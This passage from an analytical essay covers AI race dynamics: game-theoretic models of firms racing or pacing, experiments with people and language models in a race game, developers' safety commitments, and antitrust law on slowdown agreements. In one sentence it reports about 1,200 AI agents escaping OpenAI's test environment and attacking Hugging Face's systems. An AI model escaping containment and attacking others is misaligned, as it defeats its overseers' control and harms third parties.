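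Companies' support for regulation is ambiguous for the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita notes that companies may favour industry-wide rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals, so their support need not reflect public-minded restraint. Amodei's remark that an enforceable agreement is hard to get is also ambiguous, because he might believe that his own company would be tempted to cheat, or only that others would.

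A developer's behavior would be more informative if its rivals had verifiably stopped and it could continue without punishment. Until that happens, outsiders have to infer the game from the payoffs, which developers may not know much better than anyone else.

### Which beliefs imply which game

The table uses the essay's payoffs, with 0 for a joint pause and −90 for a disaster. In every row but the last, the chance of disaster is the same whether one side builds or both do.

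| Value of winning | Chance of disaster | What a safe loss is worth | Game | How sure a side must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5 (loser shares the gains) | Deadlock | Never holds back |
| 10 | 5% | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never holds back without enforcement |
| 90 | 20% | −90 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never holds back without enforcement |
| 10 | 20% | 5 (loser shares the gains) | Stag hunt | 17% |
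| 10 | 20% | −10 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 10 | 20% | −40 | Stag hunt | 67% |
| 10 | 20% for each system built | −10 | Harmony | Holds back regardless |

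## Dynamic models of AI developers who can race, slow down or stop

An AI developer can watch its rivals' progress and change its own pace in response. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026) studies two firms that can each stop developing at any time but can never start again. Their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026) lets the firms choose their speed at every moment, and resume after a pause, while safety research advances in the background. In both models the danger depends on the frontier, meaning the capability of the more advanced firm, so the trailing firm adds nothing to the danger.

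### Stopping for good

In the first model, two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Both firms face a hazard only while at least one firm is still developing. The hazard is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that none has happened yet. It never falls as the frontier advances. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

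Suppose each firm sees immediately when the other stops. A firm whose rival has stopped should then continue only while its profit's growth rate exceeds the hazard rate. For example, if development raises its profit at a rate of 80% per unit of time and the hazard rate is 50%, the extra profit is worth the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to work out how far the frontier can go in equilibrium. The upper bound is the point at which a firm that is level with its rival would no longer want to continue alone. Either firm can end the race there by stopping, because its rival will see this and stop too. The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had never started. They assume that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to develop, so the last firm to stop goes at least that far.

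In one example, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows at a rate of 30% as the firm's technology improves. When the firms are level, a firm that develops alone also gains market share, which adds another 50% to its rate of growth. The hazard starts at 20% and grows at a rate of 40%.

| Where the frontier stops | Units of development | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
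| Best common stopping point for the firms | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower bound in equilibrium | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper bound in equilibrium | 3.5 | 78% |

If both firms develop, their market shares don't change and each one's profit grows at only 30%, so they would do best to stop together when the hazard reaches 30%. But a firm that continued alone from there would gain 80%, so the firms don't stop that early in any equilibrium. With these values, there is an equilibrium in which both continue to the upper bound. If the firms can observe each other perfectly, the race does end, but only after they have taken at least twice the risk they would have chosen together.

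A firm that has stopped can't threaten to retaliate by starting again. Its rival stops because it fears the disaster too.

### Learning late that a rival has stopped

Now suppose news of a stop takes a random time to arrive. If A stops, B keeps developing until it hears the news, taking A's customers and keeping both firms in danger.

Fudenberg and Koh consider an example with a constant hazard of 1, which means a disaster arrives after one unit of time on average. A firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's, and firms discount the future at a rate of 0.1. Since the hazard exceeds 0.5, both firms would stop immediately if each learned instantly that the other had stopped. Each would then keep its current profit for ever, which is worth 10 times that profit. Racing for ever is worth only 1.18 times current profit, and stopping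 while a rival never finds out is worth 0.74 times current profit.

A firm that stops first therefore gives up some value for a chance at the 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how soon the rival learns that it has stopped. If the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, neither firm gains by stopping alone against a rival that races until it learns this, and racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist, but the firms may not reach one.

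Fifteen units is a very long delay when a disaster takes one unit on average to happen. The firms can tolerate it because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. If their discount rate were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the longest delay they could tolerate would be 3 units.

When news travels fast, each firm is tempted instead to stop second. The firm that continues longer ends up with better technology, so both may carry on past the upper bound while each waits for the other to stop. But a short delay in the news leaves little time to build a lead, and the danger grows while they wait. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does, under a condition that limits both the hazard and the harm from a rival's progress.

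### Trust, and why faster detection can hurt

So far each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Suppose instead that each firm believes its rival is rational with probability p, and that an irrational rival never stops.

Two rational firms can now stop in two ways. One can stop first and hope that the other follows. Or both can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep. In the same example, with an average delay of 2 units, stopping first is worth 3.24 if the rival is rational and 0.74 if it isn't. This beats racing if

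3.24p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 1.18,

which requires p to be at least 17.4%.

Stopping on an agreed date is worth 10 if the rival is rational. However, a firm could also keep developing past that date until it has confirmation that its rival has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is worth 5.45 if the rival is rational and 1.18 if it isn't, so a firm keeps to the date only if

10p + 0.74(1 − p) ≥ 5.45p + 1.18(1 − p).

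This requires p to be at least 8.7%.

Fudenberg and Koh use these two thresholds to divide trust into three zones. If p is below 8.7%, firms race until disaster in every equilibrium. Between 8.7% and 17.4%, stopping immediately and racing for ever are both equilibria. Above 17.4%, the chance that two rational firms race for ever has an upper bound that falls quickly as trust rises, reaching about 4% when p is 50%.

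The table shows what happens when detection gets faster.

| Average delay | p needed to stop together | p needed to stop first | If p is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 6.9% | 30.1% | Stopping and racing are both equilibria |
| 2 units | 8.7% | 17.4% | Every equilibrium races until disaster |
| 0.5 units | 18.5% | 7.9% | Rational firms stop with some probability in every equilibrium |

Halving the delay from 4 units to 2 removes the good equilibrium. Confirmation arrives sooner, so a firm loses less by waiting for it, and one with little trust in its rival no longer wants to stop on the agreed date. But if both firms wait for confirmation, neither will ever get it. Detection has to become much faster before a firm is willing to stop first. Even with a delay of half a unit, the probability that two rational firms race for ever can be as high as about 90% when p is 8.3%, though it is below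 1% when p is 50%.

These firms need little trust because the example assumes that racing is much worse than stopping, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how much trust real companies would need. More generally, a modest improvement in monitoring could backfire between developers that barely trust each other.

### Racing and pacing

In the second model, a firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh call the level that safety research can handle the safety threshold. The hazard is zero while the frontier is at or below this threshold and positive when the frontier is above it. If development pauses with the frontier above the threshold, the hazard remains until safety research catches up.

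A firm's profit grows at rate α from its own progress and shrinks at rate β from its rival's, and α is larger than β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as safety research, each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β), but they avoid the danger.

With a discount rate of r, pacing for ever from the safety threshold is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β))

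times current profit. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, racing for ever is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

The hazard may instead rise as the frontier moves away from safety. To cover this case, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the rising hazard. We can then use the formula for R with the effective hazard in place of λ.

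Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when P is at least R, which we can rearrange as

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

This is the lower cutoff. Below it, a firm at the threshold can do better than pacing by racing forever, whatever its rival does.

For the upper cutoff, suppose A is slightly ahead, its capability is exactly at the safety threshold, and B always races. If A paces for a moment, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard. So A prefers to race if

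λ ≤ (1 − g)α.

The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β. When both firms slow down, each gains because its rival is slower, but a firm that slows down alone doesn't get this benefit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's case where α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.400 and racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both firms prefer the pacing outcome. Both outcomes are still equilibria, because the hazard lies between the cutoffs. In one calculation, a firm with a small lead paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing. It gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing throughout, because losing its lead outweighs avoiding the danger for a while.

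| Effective hazard in this case | Racing by both firms | Pacing by both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

The table covers Markov-perfect equilibria, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that, above the upper cutoff, it is not an equilibrium for both firms to race in every situation, but they do not show that the firms will always pace.

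The firms' starting positions also affect whether they race or pause. Under the pacing strategies, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and the leader decides how far to go before waiting for it. If the firms are level and slightly past the safety threshold, they pause until safety research catches up. If they are too far past it, they race, because they would lose too much by waiting and the danger would last throughout. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they pause only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time. Firms that could have paced together may lose the chance if they let the frontier get too far ahead of safety research.

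Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and a constant hazard of 0.9 rules out racing as an equilibrium. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

### The threat of a race

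The firms in these equilibria don't need to remember who stopped pacing first. Fudenberg and Koh also study a grim trigger, the threat to race for ever after any departure from pacing. They prove that, for a wide range of profit functions, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level the firms will pass through. The proof requires that the hazard never exceed the upper cutoff, so that racing is a credible response to racing.

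A firm that cheats here has no period of profit before its rival retaliates, as it would in the repeated investment game. Each firm sees the other's speed at once and can match it, so cheating leads straight to a race between level firms. In the worked case, a firm that cheats gets 0.345 instead of 0.400.

The condition is demanding because it must hold at every level of capability. Suppose that for years both firms would prefer pacing, but after some future breakthrough one of them would prefer a race. That firm will stop pacing at that point, so permanent pacing is not an equilibrium even today.

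With the profit functions in the worked case, the condition is the same as the lower cutoff, so permanent pacing isn't possible at a lower hazard even if the firms remember the past. But remembering it can sometimes let them do better than pacing by taking turns to develop, if the hazard is constant and a firm's own progress is profitable enough. If the hazard is low enough and the firms discount the future enough, racing is the only outcome in any subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with both at the safety threshold.

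### Hidden progress

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model becomes visible to rivals, and starts to earn profits and create danger, only after a lag L. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds. The rival can stop the lead from growing but can't remove it.

In the worked case, with a constant hazard of 0.9, the cheat's profit grows at a rate of 1.5 until its rival finds out and at a rate of 1 afterwards. Adding up both periods, secret racing is worth

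0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L),

measured from the moment the cheat's first faster model appears.

| Lag in model time units | Value of secret racing | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

The firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is at most about 0.61 units of time. The case assumes that profit one unit away is worth only 5% of profit today, and its numbers aren't matched to the AI industry, so this limit can't be read as an estimate in months or years.

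The longest lag at which the firms can sustain pacing depends heavily on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.7, it is only 0.20 units. At 1 or above, they can sustain pacing with any lag, because neither would gain by racing even if its rival never responded. Below 0.5, they cannot sustain pacing however short the lag. Better monitoring therefore matters most when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag. In the second model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder to sustain, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news sometimes hurts. That harm comes from firms' doubts about each other's rationality, which the second model leaves out. The second model also assumes that an unreleased system can't cause a disaster. If it could, a secret race would endanger both firms before either could respond.

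### What the models assume

Neither model includes a direct cost of development, so the firms want to slow down only because of the danger. If the hazard is zero in the worked case, racing is worth 0.5 and pacing is worth 0.4, which makes the game a deadlock.

Adding a cost to racing should make restraint easier. Suppose racing used up 10% of a firm's profit and pacing used up none. Racing would then be worth 0.9/(2 + λ), and the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. This agrees with the earlier finding that more waste makes a truce easier to enforce.

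In the second model, safety research also advances at a fixed speed without anyone paying for it. In reality, each developer might prefer to let its rival fund this research, since the results would protect both. Safety researchers may also need to study advanced systems. If so, slowing the development of those systems could slow safety research too and reduce the benefit of pacing.

Both firms also know the hazard. If they disagreed about it, the more optimistic firm could keep the other in the race, as in the earlier example of disagreement about risk. In the worked case, this would happen if one firm estimated the hazard at 0.4 and the other at 0.9.

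### Third firms, open models and faster research

The formal results are mostly for two firms, but Fudenberg and Koh say the upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* extends to any number of firms with perfect observation. If one firm stops at the bound, the others see it and stop in turn. The values in the worked case of pacing would also hold for more firms if the rivals' combined effect on a firm's profit stayed the same and all of them saw cheating after the same lag. But each extra firm would make assurance harder to get, as in the stag hunt over patents.

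An open AI model, which anyone can download and modify, would take customers from the leading firms. In these dynamic models, it would not add to the danger as long as it stayed behind the frontier. It could be much harder to deal with once it passed the safety threshold, because other people could keep improving their copies even if its developer stopped work. The remaining firms would then in effect face a rival that never stops.

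In reality, a runner-up may also be dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture, but do not prove, that if a firm close behind the leader adds nearly as much danger as the leader, one firm's decision to stop could encourage the others to race for longer, because continuing becomes safer for them. They also derive a stopping rule for the case in which danger continues after every firm has stopped. Under this rule, a firm considers how much the danger would increase with further development, so a severe danger that doesn't grow with the frontier gives it no reason to stop.

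Both papers suggest that the models might apply to the United States and China, but neither analyses that rivalry separately. Foreign rivals may detect each other's progress more slowly and trust each other less. But a government that counts its citizens' losses as well as profits would have more reason to hold back, so the overall effect is unclear.

Self-accelerating research, in which AI systems help build better ones, conflicts with the assumption that both firms have the same fixed maximum speed. Suppose that in the worked case, a firm that secretly raced could afterwards develop 20% faster than its rival for ever. Its profit would grow at a rate of 1.4 instead of 1 once its rival found out. Even if the rival found out almost immediately, cheating would be worth 1/2.5 = 0.400, as much as pacing, and any longer lag would make it worth more, so the threat of a race would no longer deter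 it. This calculation keeps the hazard at 0.9. If faster development raised the hazard, cheating would be worth less. This extension of the example suggests, but does not prove, that a lasting advantage in speed could matter more than a fixed lead.

### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can test whether people respond to a rival's progress as such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them, with each person playing a company. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

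| Points per round | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Play safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Play unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

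In a race of nine rounds, each player gets 59 points if both are always safe. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. At the two higher levels, both players do much better if both stay safe. But if one player always stays safe, the other can win by being unsafe once, which is worth about 103 points at 60% and 99 at 90%.

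In the experiment, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's models, a setback affects only the player who took the risk, and a player who has lost the race can't suffer one. The experiment therefore can't show whether the risk of a shared disaster would persuade people to slow down together.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. In analyses they had not planned in advance, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a participant's choice. When the players were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development.

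The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier, so none of these results proves that one move caused the next.

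*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compares how seven language models played the same game with the published human data. It uses 60 sequences of choices from each model and 340 from people, and looks at the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
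| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The averages hide large differences in how the players behaved. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the risk was high. People varied much more. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

The models were also easy to steer. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks rather than very cautious, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's choices in this game are therefore weak evidence of how it would act with different instructions.

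GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in races among three, four and five companies, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of companies grew, but the payoffs and prompts changed too, so these figures don't isolate the effect of having more rivals.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a language model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. This model was not among the seven compared with people, so the test doesn't show how well those seven could follow the game.

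## What AI developers have tried, and whether competition law allows it

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Scripps News (2026) reports that they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better AI. Their account fits either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, since a firm that holds back alone does badly in both. The employees couldn't commit their companies to anything, so the letter was only a public signal. It may still make cheating harder to hide, because a company that broke a pact would have to conceal it from staff who had asked for one.

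### Slowing down alone

The same month, about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from OpenAI's closed test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI then paused work on its next model, Astra, and reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns by trial and error. The training pause lasted two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

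OpenAI had reasons to pause whatever its rivals did, because a developer that has just lost control of its agents risks lawsuits and angry customers if it carries on. We therefore can't infer from the pause whether OpenAI would hold back alone if the main danger were to everyone else.

In early 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. According to the law firm Cravath (2026), Anthropic no longer commits to delaying research it considers potentially dangerous if it believes it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

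If two developers both adopt this policy and are level, neither has promised to stop. If one is well ahead, it has promised to stop, but only until its rival has nearly caught up. The policy can therefore delay the frontier by at most about the length of the lead.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. The first step is to bring in embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would have much the same access to a company's systems as its own staff. According to Holland & Knight, the evaluators would check that the company follows its safety rules, report incidents as they happen and assess its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

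Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. For example, once a model could break into software at a certain success rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before developing it further or releasing it. Developers could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Finally, they would extend coordination to non-democratic governments, with international inspections.

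Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each publicly backed at least part of the plan. Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced, and Hassabis supported more coordination on safety, according to Arab48 (2026). Altman also pledged to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). But none of the reported replies included a speed, computing limit or date that a rival could check. Like the answers at Davos, they don't show whether a developer would keep to a joint slowdown.

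The effects of an agreement also depend on what it limits. A cap on computing power may lead developers to put more effort into better training methods, much as cigarette makers moved their advertising to print. A limit on the use of AI in research would be harder to police, because outsiders can't easily tell that use from ordinary programming. Safety checks tied to a model's abilities let each developer move as fast as it can pass them, which would reward good safety work. But a developer that tests its own models then has a reason not to look too hard for dangerous abilities.

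Embedded evaluators could help with that, and they could also discover a secret training run long before a new model appeared. Faster detection makes pacing easier to sustain in most of the cases that Fudenberg and Koh study. But evaluators who report only to the company that hosts them don't shorten its rivals' monitoring lag. To shorten it, they would need to tell the other developers at least whether the company was keeping to its limits, which they could do without revealing how its models work.

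A company that planned to cheat could also withdraw the evaluators' access. If the other developers learned of this quickly, they would have reason to suspect cheating, but not proof of it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's new term for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for each company to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

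The accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step. Since it contains no commitment to slow down, his support doesn't show whether Meta would join a pacing agreement.

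Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is also no common auditor or testing method. One company might therefore hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one, making the results hard for rivals to compare. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually fix this.

On 3 December 2026, officials and the six companies set dates for some of the controls, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company was to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it was to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The commitment on board committees was weaker, since the companies only "will aim to" have one meet by that date to review compliance.

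The accord's deadlines make part of it verifiable, because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve. But a company could meet every deadline while developing at full speed. The accord would slow the company down only if an auditor found a fault and the board delayed a model until engineers had fixed it.

Earlier promises that AI companies made to the White House give some idea of how long voluntary commitments last. In July 2023 the Biden administration published commitments by leading AI companies on matters such as security testing and information sharing. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to them. Only some explicitly said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't mean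 a company dropped its promises. An earlier review had found progress on testing and cybersecurity, though some of it might have happened without the commitments.

| Step | What kind of step it is | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Public signal | Evidence that staff want a joint slowdown | Any promise by a company |
| OpenAI's pause | Unilateral restraint | A real delay, if a short one | Any matching step by rivals |
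| Amodei's essay and the replies | Public signal | A rough idea of what to coordinate on | Agreed limits, detection and penalties |
| Embedded evaluators | Verifiable commitment, once they are in place | Faster detection, if rivals learn the findings | A joint limit to check |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise, verifiable in part | Deadlines and outside auditors | A limit on pace, a common test and a legal penalty |

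None of these steps is a binding agreement. Developers who wanted a binding agreement to limit their pace would first have to deal with competition law.

### How American law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

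Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking what effect they had. Agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or cut output fall under this rule if they have no purpose except to limit competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, under which the plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then try to show that it also benefited competition, such as by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

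Holland & Knight expect the legality of a pacing agreement to depend on which of these rules a court applies. A court could see the agreement as a limit on output, because the developers would be agreeing to produce fewer or weaker models. If it found no other purpose, it would probably not consider any safety argument.

Developers would therefore try to show that the slowdown was an ancillary restraint, meaning subordinate to a legitimate joint project and reasonably necessary for it. The idea goes back to an 1898 case about makers of iron pipe, *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel*. A common example is a shopkeeper who sells the shop and promises the buyer not to open another next door. The promise restrains trade, but few buyers would pay full price for the shop without that promise.

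Suppose two AI developers set up a joint laboratory to test each other's models. A rule that neither may use what it learns there to improve its own products would probably count as ancillary, because without it neither would give the other access to its models. A mutual promise not to train a larger model for a year would be harder to defend, since the laboratory could open without it. The developers would have to show that the testing couldn't work unless they slowed training.

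Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses from a violation of section 1, and each defendant may have to pay for the harm that all of them caused. The government can also bring criminal charges.

These risks weaken a truce as well as making it less attractive. In the running example, suppose the risk of a lawsuit costs each firm an expected f for every year it takes part, and a firm that cheats avoids this cost from then on. Holding back now earns a firm 10 − f a year. Cheating gains it 4 + f in the first year and loses it 4 − f in each later year. The grim trigger therefore works only if

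δ ≥ (4 + f)/8.

The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625 if f is 1, and to 0.875 if f is 3. If f is 4 or more, the firms gain nothing from a truce.

The law also bans the agreement itself, so developers could break the law by agreeing to a slowdown that none of them carried out. Private plaintiffs, however, would then have trouble showing that they had lost anything.

### Why a safety purpose may not be enough

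In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless designs and endanger the public. Without deciding whether they were right about the danger, the Court held that the rule of reason does not allow the argument that competition is itself unreasonable. It warned that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

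The Court reasoned similarly in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Ass'n* (1990). Lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented defendants too poor to pay had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They said better pay would give their clients a better defence, but the Court found the boycott illegal per se.

AI developers could argue that a slowdown, by preventing a disaster, would preserve the market they compete in. Neither the engineers nor the lawyers claimed that competition might destroy their whole market, so the argument would be new, and a court might consider it under the rule of reason. But the engineers did claim that competition endangered lives, including those of people who had never hired an engineer, and this didn't help them.

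Even under the rule of reason, a court might not count the main benefit of an agreement to slow down. Suppose a slowdown costs AI subscribers $1 billion and lowers by 5 percentage points the chance of a disaster that would cost other people $100 billion. The expected benefit is $5 billion, so society as a whole gains an expected $4 billion. But courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, not on society as a whole, so a judge might count only the $1 billion loss.

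The American government has challenged an alleged joint slowdown in technology before. In 1969 the large carmakers settled a Justice Department lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. That alleged slowdown harmed the public. AI developers would say that theirs protects it, but Section 1 contains no separate test for the two cases.

### What the joint-research law protects

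Congress has relaxed antitrust law somewhat for rivals who do research together. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began in 1984 as a law on research alone, requires courts to judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason. If the firms notify the government in time, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much.

This protection would suit a joint laboratory for safety research, and the developers could also safely share more of the work of catching up with the frontier. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to prevent misuse of confidential information or the venture's results. An agreement to slow each company's own research on stronger models would therefore probably not be protected.

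The law also protects organisations that set technical standards, but not the companies that take part in setting them. Those companies can still face triple damages if they use a standard to limit competition.

### Europe's exemption

European law is more explicit. Article 101 of the EU treaty, which the German carmakers broke, bans agreements that restrict competition, including agreements to limit technical development or investment. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

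But Article 101 also has an exemption. To qualify, an agreement must

1. improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress;
2. give consumers a fair share of the benefit;
3. include only restrictions that are indispensable to it; and
4. leave competition in place for a substantial part of the products concerned.

In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission applied this exemption to an agreement among manufacturers of nearly all of Europe's washing machines to stop selling the least energy-efficient models. Buyers would save on electricity, everyone would benefit from less pollution, and the manufacturers would still compete on price and in other ways.

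A pacing agreement might meet the condition about consumers, since AI subscribers would share in the protection from a disaster. It might also leave price competition intact. Developers would find it harder to show that the agreement is indispensable, because regulators could ask why each company couldn't adopt the safety measures alone, or why governments couldn't require them. Developers would also have to explain how a slowdown promotes progress, perhaps by arguing that a disaster would set the technology back further.

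The washing-machine makers agreed on a minimum standard that any of them could exceed. AI developers could copy this by agreeing not to release a model until it has passed certain safety tests. A cap on computing power or ability looks more like the carmakers' agreement, because it would stop a company from offering something better even if it could do so safely. Developers must judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, because the Commission stopped approving such agreements in advance in 2004.

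### Buist v. Anthropic

Six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down the improvement of these products. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is a proposed class action on behalf of individuals in the United States who have bought such subscriptions since 12 September 2026.

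The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order. According to Arab48, the order would forbid joint limits on development speed, computing power, training and release dates, but would let each company take its own safety measures. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs' objection that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to what the Supreme Court told the engineers. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears are fake.

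The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer to coordinate and his rivals' replies as acceptance. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they also argue from the order of events that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow government waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

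This evidence establishes what the executives said but leaves open what, if anything, they agreed to do. In his post, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026), Altman welcomed federal safety requirements and said OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". That could mean working with rivals to slow down, or letting evaluators into OpenAI's own offices. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more because it concerns joint work, though companies can work together on safety without slowing anything down.

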